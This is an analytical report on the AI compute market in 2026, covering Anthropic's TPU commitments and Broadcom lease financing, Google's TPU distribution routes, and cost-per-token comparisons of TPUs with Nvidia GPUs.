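The leases could be worth more than $125.2 billion. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), based on the site's own ledger of computing contracts, lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable. Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $276.2 billion of that, which leaves $165.5 billion for everything else. One figure given for the TPU leases through Broadcom, $161.2 billion, would just fit within that remainder, though it may include interest or leases that had already begun. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits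 show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in interest-bearing notes instead of cash.

Anthropic expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity that Google and other providers will deliver between 2028 and 2031. It leaves this estimate out of its table of contractual obligations because the amount depends on prices, how much capacity arrives, how Anthropic deploys it, and other conditions.

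| Commitment | Amount | Period | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spending with Google, partly on TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Owed whatever Anthropic uses, unless Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Equipment leases, very probably for TPUs through Broadcom | $125 billion to $165 billion | Five-year leases | Apparently non-cancelable |
| Further TPU capacity from Google and others | $125 billion to $150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | An estimate that depends on delivery, price and other conditions |

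Anthropic pays about $41 billion a year while the Google minimum and the leases are both in effect. Part of that covers buildings and electricity, and the total is a tenth of the roughly $410 billion in revenue that Nvidia is likely to earn in fiscal 2027. This one customer's contracts are therefore large enough to matter to Nvidia but far too small to threaten its position.

Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion by 2029 on Nvidia-based capacity from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. But this agreement is much easier to leave than its TPU commitments. After initial periods ending in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Zinner. If Anthropic's growth slowed, it would still have to pay for its TPUs, but it could give up the SpaceXAI capacity. Nvidia would keep the money from selling those GPUs, but other customers might then use them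 instead of buying new ones.

Anthropic's orders are also weaker evidence about inference than they may seem. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers and most going to research and development. The largest known TPU customer therefore isn't buying mainly to answer users' questions, although developing a model also involves a lot of sampling, for which Google recommends TPU 8i.

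### Why the totals range from $517 billion to $900 billion

Press reports give very different totals for Anthropic's commitments because they count different contracts at different dates. None of the totals is for TPUs alone.

In September 2026 The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* put the total at $517 billion. The S-1 didn't settle the matter at first. Anthropic had left the totals in its table of obligations blank, so reporters had to work with amounts from elsewhere in the document. Forlini added $417 billion of contracts with various providers to the estimate for TPU capacity from 2028:

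$417 billion + $125 billion = $542 billion

$417 billion + $150 billion = $567 billion

Anthropic signed its large agreements with Google and Amazon in March and April 2026, so she is probably misreading the $417 billion when she describes it as a deal signed on 31 December 2025.

Three days later, Tom's Hardware gave a total of $800 billion in the headline of Downing's article. That figure may include two items that Forlini reported separately, $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI and $125.2 billion in rent. Adding both to her total gives $788 billion to $813 billion.

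Anthropic filled in the table of its compute commitments on 2 November, with a total of $895.4 billion. By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). This is the best figure for what Anthropic has signed, but it leaves out the estimate for TPU capacity from 2028, which would take the total past $1 trillion. It also runs to 2045 and includes long leases on buildings and power. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from Cape Fear Advisors, gives the example of a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts that the data center company TeraWulf recorded at a campus in Kentucky.

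The Google minimum and the equipment leases total $246 billion to $287 billion, or 27% to 32% of the $900.9 billion. The TPU share is lower because the Google minimum also covers other services. A headline figure of "$900 billion" is therefore at least three times Anthropic's firm TPU commitments.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began renting TPUs through Google Cloud in mid-2025. On 27 October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips* reported that OpenAI also planned to buy them, citing one person familiar with the matter and giving no financial terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google's Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) reported the same plan a day later, also citing one unnamed person, and added that the final terms weren't yet known. Both news organizations may have spoken to the same person, so the second report only modestly confirms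 the first. OpenAI and Google declined to comment to Bloomberg.

Other evidence also makes the plan plausible. OpenAI's search for an engineer to lead its TPU work would make little sense if the company expected to rent only a few. A week before the reports, OpenAI said it would offer its models through Google Cloud, according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to buy Google's AI chips, The Information reports* (2026). If Google runs those models in its own data centers, both companies will benefit from the models running well on TPUs.

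None of this amounts to an order, and a purchase would have to be very large to change OpenAI's mix of suppliers. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts for OpenAI, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. A $10 billion TPU order would add little more than 1% to that total. But most of these contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of that spending OpenAI could move to TPUs.

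OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, could limit its need for TPUs in the long run. OpenAI developed the chip with Broadcom, unveiled it in June 2026 as the first of several generations, and planned to start using it by the end of the year. Richard Ho, who runs OpenAI's chip team, previously worked on TPUs at Google. New chips usually take time to reach large volumes, so OpenAI may want TPUs to fill the gap. If it later replaced them with Jalapeño, Google would lose a customer, but Broadcom would keep OpenAI's business.

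### Meta and Apple

*Google unveils two new specialised AI chips* (Kitson, November 2026) named Oracle, Meta and Apple as major TPU customers but didn't say what any of them had signed. Oracle's role is to rent TPUs to others, while Meta and Apple would use them for their own models.

When TPU 8 appeared, Meta's interest in TPUs was publicly known only from press reports. In November 2025, reporters described talks in which Meta considered renting TPUs in 2026 and installing them in its own data centers from 2027. Meta had signed a rental deal worth billions of dollars, according to a February 2026 report. Neither report came with a published contract. Renting would also be a smaller commitment than installing TPUs in its own data centers, because Meta could stop at the end of the rental term and would have no hardware to replace.

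Apple reported in a 2024 paper that it trained the larger of two models on 8,192 fourth-generation TPUs and the smaller one, for phones, on 2,048 TPU v5p chips. Together these chips are about 1% of the million in Anthropic's October 2025 agreement. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple will therefore probably depend on TPUs for some time, but it could do so as a Gemini customer without ever ordering a TPU 8.

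### Why a developer buys chips from a competitor

The shortage of computing power is the simplest explanation for Anthropic's orders. Its annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by early April. According to The Information, demand for Claude Code and Cowork, its agents for programming and office work, took the company by surprise. It then signed with nearly every supplier that had capacity. It even agreed to pay SpaceXAI, another competitor, about $3.1 billion a month for Nvidia GPUs, which it would hardly have done if it simply preferred TPUs.

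Running short of computing capacity is expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term capacity. A developer that orders capacity years ahead can avoid some of these costs, even if the supplier is a rival.

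Price probably matters too, but Anthropic blacked out the price per pod in the contracts it published, so it's impossible to tell from them how much. Estimates of how much cheaper TPUs are than Nvidia's GPUs still come from outside analysts.

Anthropic gives more weight to having several suppliers. It says this lets it match each job to the most suitable chip and keep its service running if one platform has problems. It built software that distributes work across TPUs, Trainium chips and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, which Forlini quotes it as saying took "years of significant investment". Anthropic has thus already done most of the work needed to switch between chips, which should help it negotiate. But its minimum payments to Google weaken that advantage. If Nvidia offered a much better price next year, Anthropic could move the work quickly, but it would still owe Google the minimum.

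Anthropic's S-1 describes the risks of buying from rivals. Google, Amazon and Microsoft need chips for their own AI products and could serve themselves first in a shortage. They could also learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders. The confidential computing in TPU 8tx can protect a model's weights, but Google can still see how much capacity Anthropic wants and when. A direct lease of the equipment reduces the shortage risk, because Google can't easily take back chips that Anthropic already controls in another company's building.

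Nvidia also develops AI models, but it doesn't run a chatbot business on the scale of Google's. A developer that worries about helping a competitor therefore has a reason to stay with Nvidia, even if TPUs are somewhat cheaper. So far, the shortage has kept Anthropic from turning down TPUs for this reason, but this concern may matter more once buyers have a choice.

### Why Google sells to its rivals

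Since TPUs are scarce, it might seem better for Google to keep them for Gemini and let its rivals go short.

Refusing to supply rival AI developers would delay them for a while, but they have other suppliers, and much of the business would go to Nvidia and Amazon. Anthropic has agreements with Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, and OpenAI has even larger ones with Oracle and Microsoft.

Outside sales also make Google's own chips cheaper, because designing a chip costs roughly the same however many a company makes. A hypothetical $3 billion development cost for one TPU generation would add $3,000 to the cost of each chip if Google made a million, but only $750 if it made four million. Larger orders also help Google secure scarce memory and factory capacity.

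TPU software also benefits, because engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI find faults and improve tools when they adapt the most advanced models to the chips. Some of that work reaches other customers. Google would have to pay a great deal to get the same testing from its own staff.

Selling to Anthropic is also a hedge for Google. If Claude takes customers from Gemini, Google loses some AI revenue but earns more from selling computing, and its Anthropic shares become more valuable.

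### How much depends on one customer

Very few companies sign computing contracts on this scale. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion in AIStockWire's ledger. That percentage is rough because the ledger counts optional amounts in full and omits undisclosed contracts.

For TPUs the concentration looks even greater. Nearly all of the firm commitments with a published amount come from Anthropic, so the signed contracts on record in early December don't yet refute Jensen Huang's claim that Anthropic is a special case. But Anthropic had to publish its terms because it was going public. OpenAI is still private, and Meta and Apple don't have to list each supplier, so Google may have other large orders that haven't been disclosed. A signed purchase by OpenAI would be the clearest evidence that Huang was wrong.

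Google's income therefore depends heavily on whether Anthropic can pay, which it very likely can for the next year or two. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its commitments require it to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months from 30 September.

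The bills get larger after the first year. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of the $900.9 billion to come due before the end of 2030. Subtracting the first year leaves $380.9 billion for the following three and a quarter years, or about $117 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure. To keep to that proportion, it would need average revenue of about $200 billion a year, three times its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion.

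Anthropic could reach that level. Its revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, and at that pace it would triple in less than a year. Growth could slow a great deal and still be enough, but if revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would run out of cash well before 2030. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, which it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. That rule is cautious, but it depends on accurate forecasts. A few months later demand far exceeded Anthropic's expectations, and in the future it could fall short of them.

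Google also has to deliver, because, as Sean points out, a minimum commitment turns into revenue only as Google builds the capacity, connects it to power and hands it over. Microsoft's agreement with Anthropic explicitly lets Anthropic cancel capacity that never arrives. The published summary of Google's agreement has no such clause, but the minimum is subject to adjustments and exceptions. If TPUs come late, Google will be paid late at best, and Anthropic will have to look for other chips in the meantime, most likely from Nvidia or Amazon.

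### Google's stake in Anthropic

Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, according to court documents cited by Fortune (2026). At the spring funding round's $965 billion valuation, the stake was worth about $135 billion, more than Anthropic's minimum spending with Google over seven years. The shares carry no voting rights, and the agreements limit Google's holding to 14.99% unless Google waives the cap.

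Google bought about $10 billion of these shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, the same month as the hosting agreement. It also promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. This second commitment falls by up to $10 billion if Google uses an option to buy shares at the public offering price (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use*, 2026).

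Some of the money Anthropic pays for TPUs may therefore have come from Google. As with Nvidia's investments in its customers, this raises the question of how much of the demand would exist without the seller's money. Most of Anthropic's demand would, because even if Google provided the full $30 billion and Anthropic spent all of it on Google's cloud, it would cover only about a quarter of the $121.3 billion minimum, or less than an eighth with the equipment leases included. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors.

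Google's stake in Anthropic makes its position riskier if Anthropic gets into trouble. Google can defer part of its promised funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Anthropic would then lose access to that money when it most needed it to pay its computing bills. Google could avoid investing more, but its stake would be worth less and its largest known TPU customer would be struggling to pay.

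## How Google supplies TPUs outside its own cloud

Anthropic's leased TPUs are in buildings that Google neither owns nor runs, which is a recent development. In late 2024, customers got Trillium, Google's newest TPU at the time, through Google Cloud, according to AIwire's *Role Reversal* (2024). Google and its partners have since opened or announced several other ways to get TPUs, which differ in who takes the risk.

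| Route | Who owns the chips | Who runs them | Who pays | Who loses first if demand falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Google | Google | Customers, through rent | Google, beyond any minimum a customer owes |
| Direct sale | The customer | The customer | The customer | The customer |
| Lease through Broadcom | A financing vehicle | Anthropic, in data centers that Fluidstack rents | Anthropic | Anthropic, which owes five years' rent |
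| Sale to a neocloud | The neocloud | The neocloud | The neocloud's customers | The neocloud |
| Blackstone venture | Presumably the venture | The venture, with Google's help | The venture's customers | Blackstone and any other owners |
| Oracle | Not disclosed | Oracle, at least in part | Oracle's customers | Whoever owns the chips |

To rent out TPUs, Google has to pay for the chips, the building and the power connection long before the rent covers them. Morgan Stanley assumes that the systems sell for $27 billion per gigawatt at a 30% margin, which implies that they cost Google about $19 billion per gigawatt, excluding the site. If Google sells them instead, the buyer provides the site and pays the full $27 billion, but Google gives up years of rent.

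### Sales to customers and neoclouds

In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet recorded revenue from a "limited number" of agreements to supply TPU systems, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026). The agreements cover specialized, very large workloads on infrastructure that customers require or provide. These customers may already have a site with power or need to keep their data on their own premises.

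Buying a TPU is riskier than buying a GPU. A company with too many Nvidia GPUs can sell them or rent them to almost any AI developer, but a used TPU is valuable only to a company that has software for it and can get Google's support.

Neoclouds face the same problem, because they need new tenants whenever a customer leaves. Google dealt with this at Fluidstack by lining up the tenant and guaranteeing the rent. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five data center projects that Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic's TPUs. Together they have 1.43 gigawatts of capacity and $15.2 billion of debt.

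At one of them, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf is responsible for finishing the buildings, and its project companies borrowed $3.2 billion to build and own them. Fluidstack has a ten-year lease, which it can extend twice by five years, and starts paying rent on each building when it is ready. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for operating services. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

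Even with Google's support, the Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75% interest. Epoch AI thinks lenders were still charging for possible construction delays and for the limits on what Google had promised. Across the five projects, the debt is less than $11 billion per gigawatt, well under half the price of the TPU systems that will fill them. Guaranteeing rent on the data centers helps Google place these more expensive systems.

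In July 2026 Google was reportedly courting neoclouds that had built their businesses around Nvidia (Chen, 2026, *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers*). A neocloud that bought TPUs for its own customers would take on more risk than Fluidstack, which has Anthropic as a tenant. It would probably want a low price or a guarantee from Google. SemiAnalysis had described TPUs as off limits to seven neoclouds that Nvidia had invested in, so a signed order from one of them would be good evidence that Nvidia's hold on these companies was weakening.

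On 19 May Google also announced a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone to create a new cloud company. Blackstone committed an initial $5 billion in equity. Google will supply TPUs, software and services, and the partners expect 500 megawatts of capacity in 2027. At $27 billion per gigawatt, the TPU systems alone would cost $13.5 billion, so the venture will have to borrow heavily, raise more equity or pay Google over time.

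### Oracle

Oracle (2026) announced on 27 October that it plans to offer TPUs through its cloud from 2027, adding capacity over several years. Google had never before supplied the chips to another hyperscaler, according to Deutscher's *Oracle brings Google's TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations* (2026).

Oracle's TPUs will exchange data over Google's own links and optical switches, so Oracle can't simply plug them into its existing servers. Oracle's Acceleron network will connect the TPU clusters to its databases and storage. A bank that keeps its records in Oracle's cloud could therefore run a model on TPUs without first moving the records to Google.

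Oracle hasn't disclosed how much TPU capacity it will install, which could be a few pods or several hundred megawatts. Customers can't yet compare Oracle's TPU prices with Google's or with Oracle's own GPU prices, because Oracle hasn't said what it will charge. EconoTimes reports that the companies haven't announced locations or financial terms either.

The financial terms determine who bears the risk. Oracle will supply power, cooling and data center networking, so Google could keep the chips and pay Oracle to host them, or Oracle could buy or lease them. Oracle has a reason to avoid buying them, since it is using up cash at an "alarming rate", according to *Oracle Rises 5% as Google TPUs Come to Oracle Cloud* (Moadel, 2026).

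Oracle also expanded its agreement with Nvidia that day, and plans to add Cerebras chips and OpenAI's Jalapeño. Its customers will be able to choose TPUs, but Oracle has no evident reason to steer them away from Nvidia.

### How Anthropic leases TPUs through Broadcom

Anthropic needed more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and didn't want to pay for them all at once. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, arranged a lease instead, which works in five steps:

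1. Anthropic commits to leasing the systems for five years.
2. A company called AI XPV Platform raises the money to buy them. It is a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold the assets and debts of a particular deal.
3. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and the vehicle buys the racks.
4. Anthropic pays rent, which the vehicle uses to pay interest and repay the lenders.
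5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then covers most of what the lenders are still owed.

Funds managed by Apollo led the lending, alongside Blackstone and global banks. Atlas SP Partners, part of Apollo, also provided the equity and in effect owns the vehicle, according to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. The vehicle raised its money in four layers.

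| Layer | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support | Known investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior debt | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Banks |
| A2, senior debt | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Institutions, including Apollo's insurer Athene |
| B, junior debt | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Not named |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | None | No | Atlas SP Partners |

Debt makes up almost 98% of the total, so the owner has put in very little of its own money. The average interest rate is about 6% if Treasury yields are near 4%. If the rent repaid all the debt in five equal yearly payments, Anthropic would pay about $8.2 billion a year, or $41 billion altogether. The actual rent could be lower if the vehicle expects to sell the racks for a good price at the end.

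Investors would fare very differently in a default. Suppose the vehicle defaults after two years, still owing $18 billion to senior lenders and $4 billion to junior ones, and the racks sell for $10 billion. The senior lenders get the $10 billion, and Broadcom pays them the remaining $8 billion. The junior lenders lose their $4 billion, and Atlas loses whatever equity it still has in the vehicle.

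Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* points out that Broadcom's quarterly report puts its maximum exposure at $29 billion. That exposure grows as racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays. If Anthropic defaulted, the loss would depend on the price of used TPUs, which none of the companies' filings gives. A default might also come during a wider slump in AI, when used accelerators of every kind would be cheap.

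Epoch AI takes the deal as evidence that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of AI computing. Lenders committed a very large sum against one young company's rent. But only 13% of the debt lacked Broadcom's support, and those lenders wanted 2.75 percentage points more interest than the A2 lenders. On $24 billion, that difference comes to $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise is worth at most that much, because the A2 lenders are also repaid first.

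A second, larger deal followed. In August Broadcom was in talks with Apollo and Blackstone about more than $60 billion of debt for chips, according to Dina's *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (2026). Broadcom's 26 October announcement, *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), describes a new vehicle that will buy accelerators and network equipment and lease them to Anthropic. The three banks are arranging the first-lien debt, which has first claim on the equipment. Blackstone alone is providing the committed second-lien debt, and the announcement doesn't list Apollo among the lead partners. Broadcom again promises to support the equipment's resale value, up to the amount of the first-lien debt.

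At $27 billion per gigawatt, $63 billion would pay for about 2.3 gigawatts. Deliveries start in 2027, so these systems will presumably be TPU 8 or later, whereas the first deal probably covers mostly Ironwood.

It's less clear how Google and Broadcom divide the purchase price. Cape Fear Advisors describe the first vehicle as paying Google for the hardware, but Broadcom's October announcement refers to the purchase of Broadcom accelerators. Tom's Hardware reports that the bank Mizuho expected Broadcom to earn $21 billion from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027. If Broadcom is the direct seller, some of the TPUs Anthropic receives may add much less to Google's sales than their full price.

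### The $42 billion of notes

Broadcom has also agreed to let Anthropic postpone some of its rent. Under an agreement dated 31 March 2026, an Anthropic subsidiary can pay its quarterly equipment fees with up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later. Anthropic receives no cash, although news reports called this a loan. The $42 billion limit is about a third of the $125.2 billion Anthropic has committed to five-year TPU leases, according to 财联社's *Anthropic上市文件披露：博通将提供最高420亿美元融资* (2026), a Chinese news agency's account of the prospectus.

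The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period, as Rijo found in the S-1 exhibits. Each quarter, Broadcom adds the interest to the debt instead of collecting it. If Anthropic postponed $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe:

At 9%: $1 billion × 1.0225²⁰ = $1.56 billion

At 13%: $1 billion × 1.0325²⁰ = $1.90 billion

The 9% rate is only slightly above the 8.5% that lenders charged on the first vehicle's junior debt. But the notes can convert into Anthropic shares, so Broadcom could gain if the share price rises. Anthropic had ample cash at the end of September and didn't expect to issue any notes before its share sale, so for now they seem to be a backup way to pay the rent.

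That reserve may be unavailable when Anthropic needs it most. Some kinds of default could make a large part of its lease payments due immediately and cut off its access to the notes. At the same time, Broadcom could have to pay the vehicles' lenders while holding notes from a company in default. It would also lose orders from Anthropic, which expects to become Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027. In its April agreement, Broadcom acknowledged that Anthropic's use of the capacity is "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success".

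Anthropic warns in a filing of potential conflicts of interest because Broadcom both supplies its hardware and finances it, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026). Broadcom's decisions on prices and hardware could limit how much computing Anthropic can buy. 财联社 reports that Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, thinks Broadcom had to offer financing because Nvidia was using so much of its own money to support sales.

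Unlike Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio, which covers land, power and buildings, Broadcom's support covers the resale value of the accelerators. This suggests that lenders don't yet trust the market for used TPUs.

Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want AI XPV to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028. That goal includes OpenAI, which has its own Broadcom chip, so the total isn't limited to TPUs.

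### How this compares with Nvidia's reach

Export controls aside, any cloud or company can buy Nvidia's chips, though it may have to wait during a shortage. A university that orders one server can use much of the same software as a hyperscaler that orders thousands of racks.

The new routes for TPUs mainly serve customers that need a great deal of computing and can negotiate with Google or Broadcom. These routes are enough for Google to compete for the largest orders. Smaller customers can rent TPUs, but a company that wants a single server of accelerators in its own office still has no obvious way to buy one with TPUs, while it can order one with Nvidia GPUs from an ordinary server maker.

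## What the same work costs on TPU 8 and on Nvidia's chips

As of early December 2026, there was apparently no independent test of TPU 8 from a benchmark organization or an academic group. The nearest substitute is a September test of Ironwood, the previous TPU generation. Ironwood usually did the same inference more cheaply than Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, but the test left out some of Nvidia's strengths.

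### Peak speed, memory and price

| | TPU 8t (training chip) | TPU 8i (inference chip) | Blackwell (GB200) | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak four-bit petaflops | 12.6 | 10.1 | About 10 for training or inference | 35 for training, 50 for inference |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB | 192 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM speed (TB per second) | 6.5 | 8.6 | About 8 | 19.2 |
| Chips in a tightly linked group | 9,600 | 1,152, up to 1,024 active | 72 | 72 |

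The TPU figures come from Gupta and Mugazambi, and the Vera Rubin figures from Nvidia's product page. Nvidia's 50 petaflops for inference is a "sparse" figure, which assumes the chip can skip some multiplications by zero. The 35 petaflops for training is a dense figure, which includes every multiplication, and is probably the fairer comparison with Google's.

The Blackwell column is less exact. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia described Rubin in January as 5 times as fast as Blackwell in inference and 3.5 times as fast in training, which implies about 10 petaflops for Blackwell in both cases. The memory size is from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server*, and the memory speed follows from a comparison by the cloud company Lambda. Specifications also change before chips ship. Nvidia announced 22 terabytes a second for Rubin's memory and now lists 19.2.

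Chip for chip, Rubin is far ahead. It has 2.8 times the peak training speed of TPU 8t and reads its memory 2.2 times as fast as TPU 8i. But it also costs much more. Morgan Stanley's estimate for one large TPU order came to about $35,000 per chip. Nvidia's estimate for 1.5 million GPUs and the equipment around them works out at $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU. If these prices hold for TPU 8 and Rubin, a buyer pays roughly:

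| | TPU 8 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Per petaflop of peak training speed | $2,800 (8t) | $2,900 to $3,800 |
| Per terabyte a second of memory speed | $4,100 (8i) | $5,200 to $6,900 |

Nvidia's lead in training speed disappears once price is taken into account, and TPU 8i costs 22% to 41% less per unit of memory speed, which often limits inference. These prices are rough, and the TPU order may not be for TPU 8, but they show that the speed of a single chip is a poor guide to cost.

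It would take 48 Vera Rubin racks to match the peak speed of one TPU 8t superpod (120,960 petaflops ÷ 2,520 per rack). Each Rubin GPU can exchange 3 terabytes a second with the others in its rack, but only 0.45 with chips outside it. TPU 8t keeps its fast links across all 9,600 chips, though each chip links directly only to its neighbors. How much the wider fast links help depends on the job, because training runs that developers can divide neatly between racks lose little from the slower connection.

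### The cost of useful work

Purchase price and peak speed are only two parts of the calculation:

Cost per unit of useful work = cost per chip-hour ÷ (peak work per hour × share of peak reached × share of time not lost to faults)

The cost per chip-hour includes the purchase price, spread over the chip's working life, plus power, the building, staff and interest. Electricity is a small part of it. Nvidia's specifications for a 100-megawatt site include 40,000 Rubin GPUs, so each one, with its share of everything else on the site, uses 2.5 kilowatts. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 20 cents an hour, while a $100,000 purchase price spread over five years is $2.28 an hour. Energy efficiency still matters where the power supply limits how much computing a site can run.

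The share of its peak speed that a chip reaches can matter more than either. An accelerator falls short of its peak when it has to wait for memory or other chips, or when its work is badly arranged. Google reached up to 52% of Ironwood's peak when training Qwen3-8B, a small language model, according to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). A chip that reaches 52% of its peak does 30% more work than one with the same peak that reaches 40%, which would outweigh a small difference in price per petaflop.

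Faults usually make a smaller difference. Google's target is for TPU 8t to spend 97% of its time on useful training, which would get about 8% more work done than spending 90%.

For inference, a tester can count the tokens a chip produces, which already reflects how much of its peak performance the chip reaches. The cost per token is the cost per chip-hour divided by the tokens the chip produces per hour.

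### SemiAnalysis's test of Ironwood

*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), published on 7 September, reports what SemiAnalysis calls the first third-party inference results for Ironwood. The results come from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's benchmark for accelerators and the software that serves models on them. The model tested was Qwen3.5 397B, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion weights, run in eight-bit precision. The main test used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000.

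SemiAnalysis compared Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300, using hourly costs for large buyers from its own cost-of-ownership model. The table applies the formula at about 20 tokens a second per user. SemiAnalysis published the token speeds and the $1.03 hourly cost for Google. The other hourly costs are calculated from the differences in performance per dollar that it reported.

| Chip and owner | Cost per chip-hour | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
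|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood, Google's own use | $1.03 | 9,364 | 3.1 cents |
| Ironwood, outside buyer | $1.21 | 9,364 | 3.6 cents |
| B200 | $1.73 | 8,903 | 5.4 cents |
| B300 | $2.26 | 8,925 | 7.0 cents |

For the outside buyer, for example:

$1.21 ÷ (9,364 × 3,600 seconds) × 1 million = $0.036

The tokens look so cheap because they include the prompt, which a chip can process many tokens at a time.

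Ironwood thus does 50% more work per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. Almost all of this advantage comes from its lower price, since Ironwood is only 5% faster. Its hourly cost is 30% below the B200's. The analyst Mandeep Singh estimated the same gap, though he may have drawn on similar data.

The advantage shrinks when users want faster answers. At 100 tokens a second per user, Ironwood costs 18.1 cents per million tokens, the B200 22.2 cents and the B300 27.6 cents. At that speed, the B200 is about 17% faster than Ironwood but costs 43% more per hour. If the operator wants half of all responses to finish within 20 seconds, Ironwood saves only 8% compared with the B200, and at around 30 seconds the B200 is slightly cheaper. At the setting with the 50% advantage, users waited longer for the first token on Ironwood, an average of 5.4 seconds, compared with 3.8 on the B200 and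 2.4 on the B300.

The test probably favored Ironwood. It used eight-bit numbers because Ironwood, unlike Blackwell, has no circuits for four-bit arithmetic. Ibarra and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia still leads when its GPUs run in four bits, at some loss of quality. The B300 costs 31% more per hour than the B200 but was hardly any faster here, so the test probably made little use of what B300 buyers pay extra for. Ironwood's 50% advantage over the B200 is therefore a better guide than its 96% advantage over the B300.

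The test also left out Nvidia's large racks and a technique called disaggregated serving, in which some chips read prompts and others generate answers, which lets operators tune each group for its task. When SemiAnalysis compared a GB300 rack using this technique with Ironwood chips that each did both jobs, the rack did about 30% more work per dollar at medium response times and about the same at the shortest and longest. Google has used the technique for Gemini for years but was still preparing it for outside customers, so Ironwood may catch up.

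The comparison also depends on the model. Google chose to optimize Qwen3.5 first, and engineers spent hundreds of hours on it. Other models may use a TPU less efficiently. Ironwood's multipliers form a 256-by-256 grid, and when a model's tables are narrower than that, the compiler fills the empty columns with zeros. In Llama 3 8B, one important dimension of the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, is 128, so the main multiplications in those layers can use at most half the grid. In gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, that dimension is 64, so they can use at most a quarter of the grid. Nvidia's GPUs multiply in smaller blocks and lose almost nothing on such shapes.

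However, Nvidia's software for serving open models was mature, while Google's was still in private testing. Small changes produced large gains. Rearranging cached data, for example, doubled the number of memory pages available for conversations and raised throughput by 16.5% with 128 simultaneous requests.

SemiAnalysis predicts that TPU 8i will compete with Vera Rubin racks because the chip adds four-bit arithmetic. It plans to test both in that format. Google says TPU 8i does up to 1.8 times as much inference per dollar as Ironwood, which could cut Ironwood's 18.1 cents to about 10. Nvidia says Vera Rubin serves tokens at a tenth of Blackwell's cost, which would cut the B200's 22.2 cents to about 2. Nvidia's claim is for highly interactive use of one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on prompts of 32,000 tokens, a task that older racks probably handle especially badly. The saving can't be tenfold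 for all inference, because Rubin's memory is only 2.4 times as fast as Blackwell's and its systems cost more.

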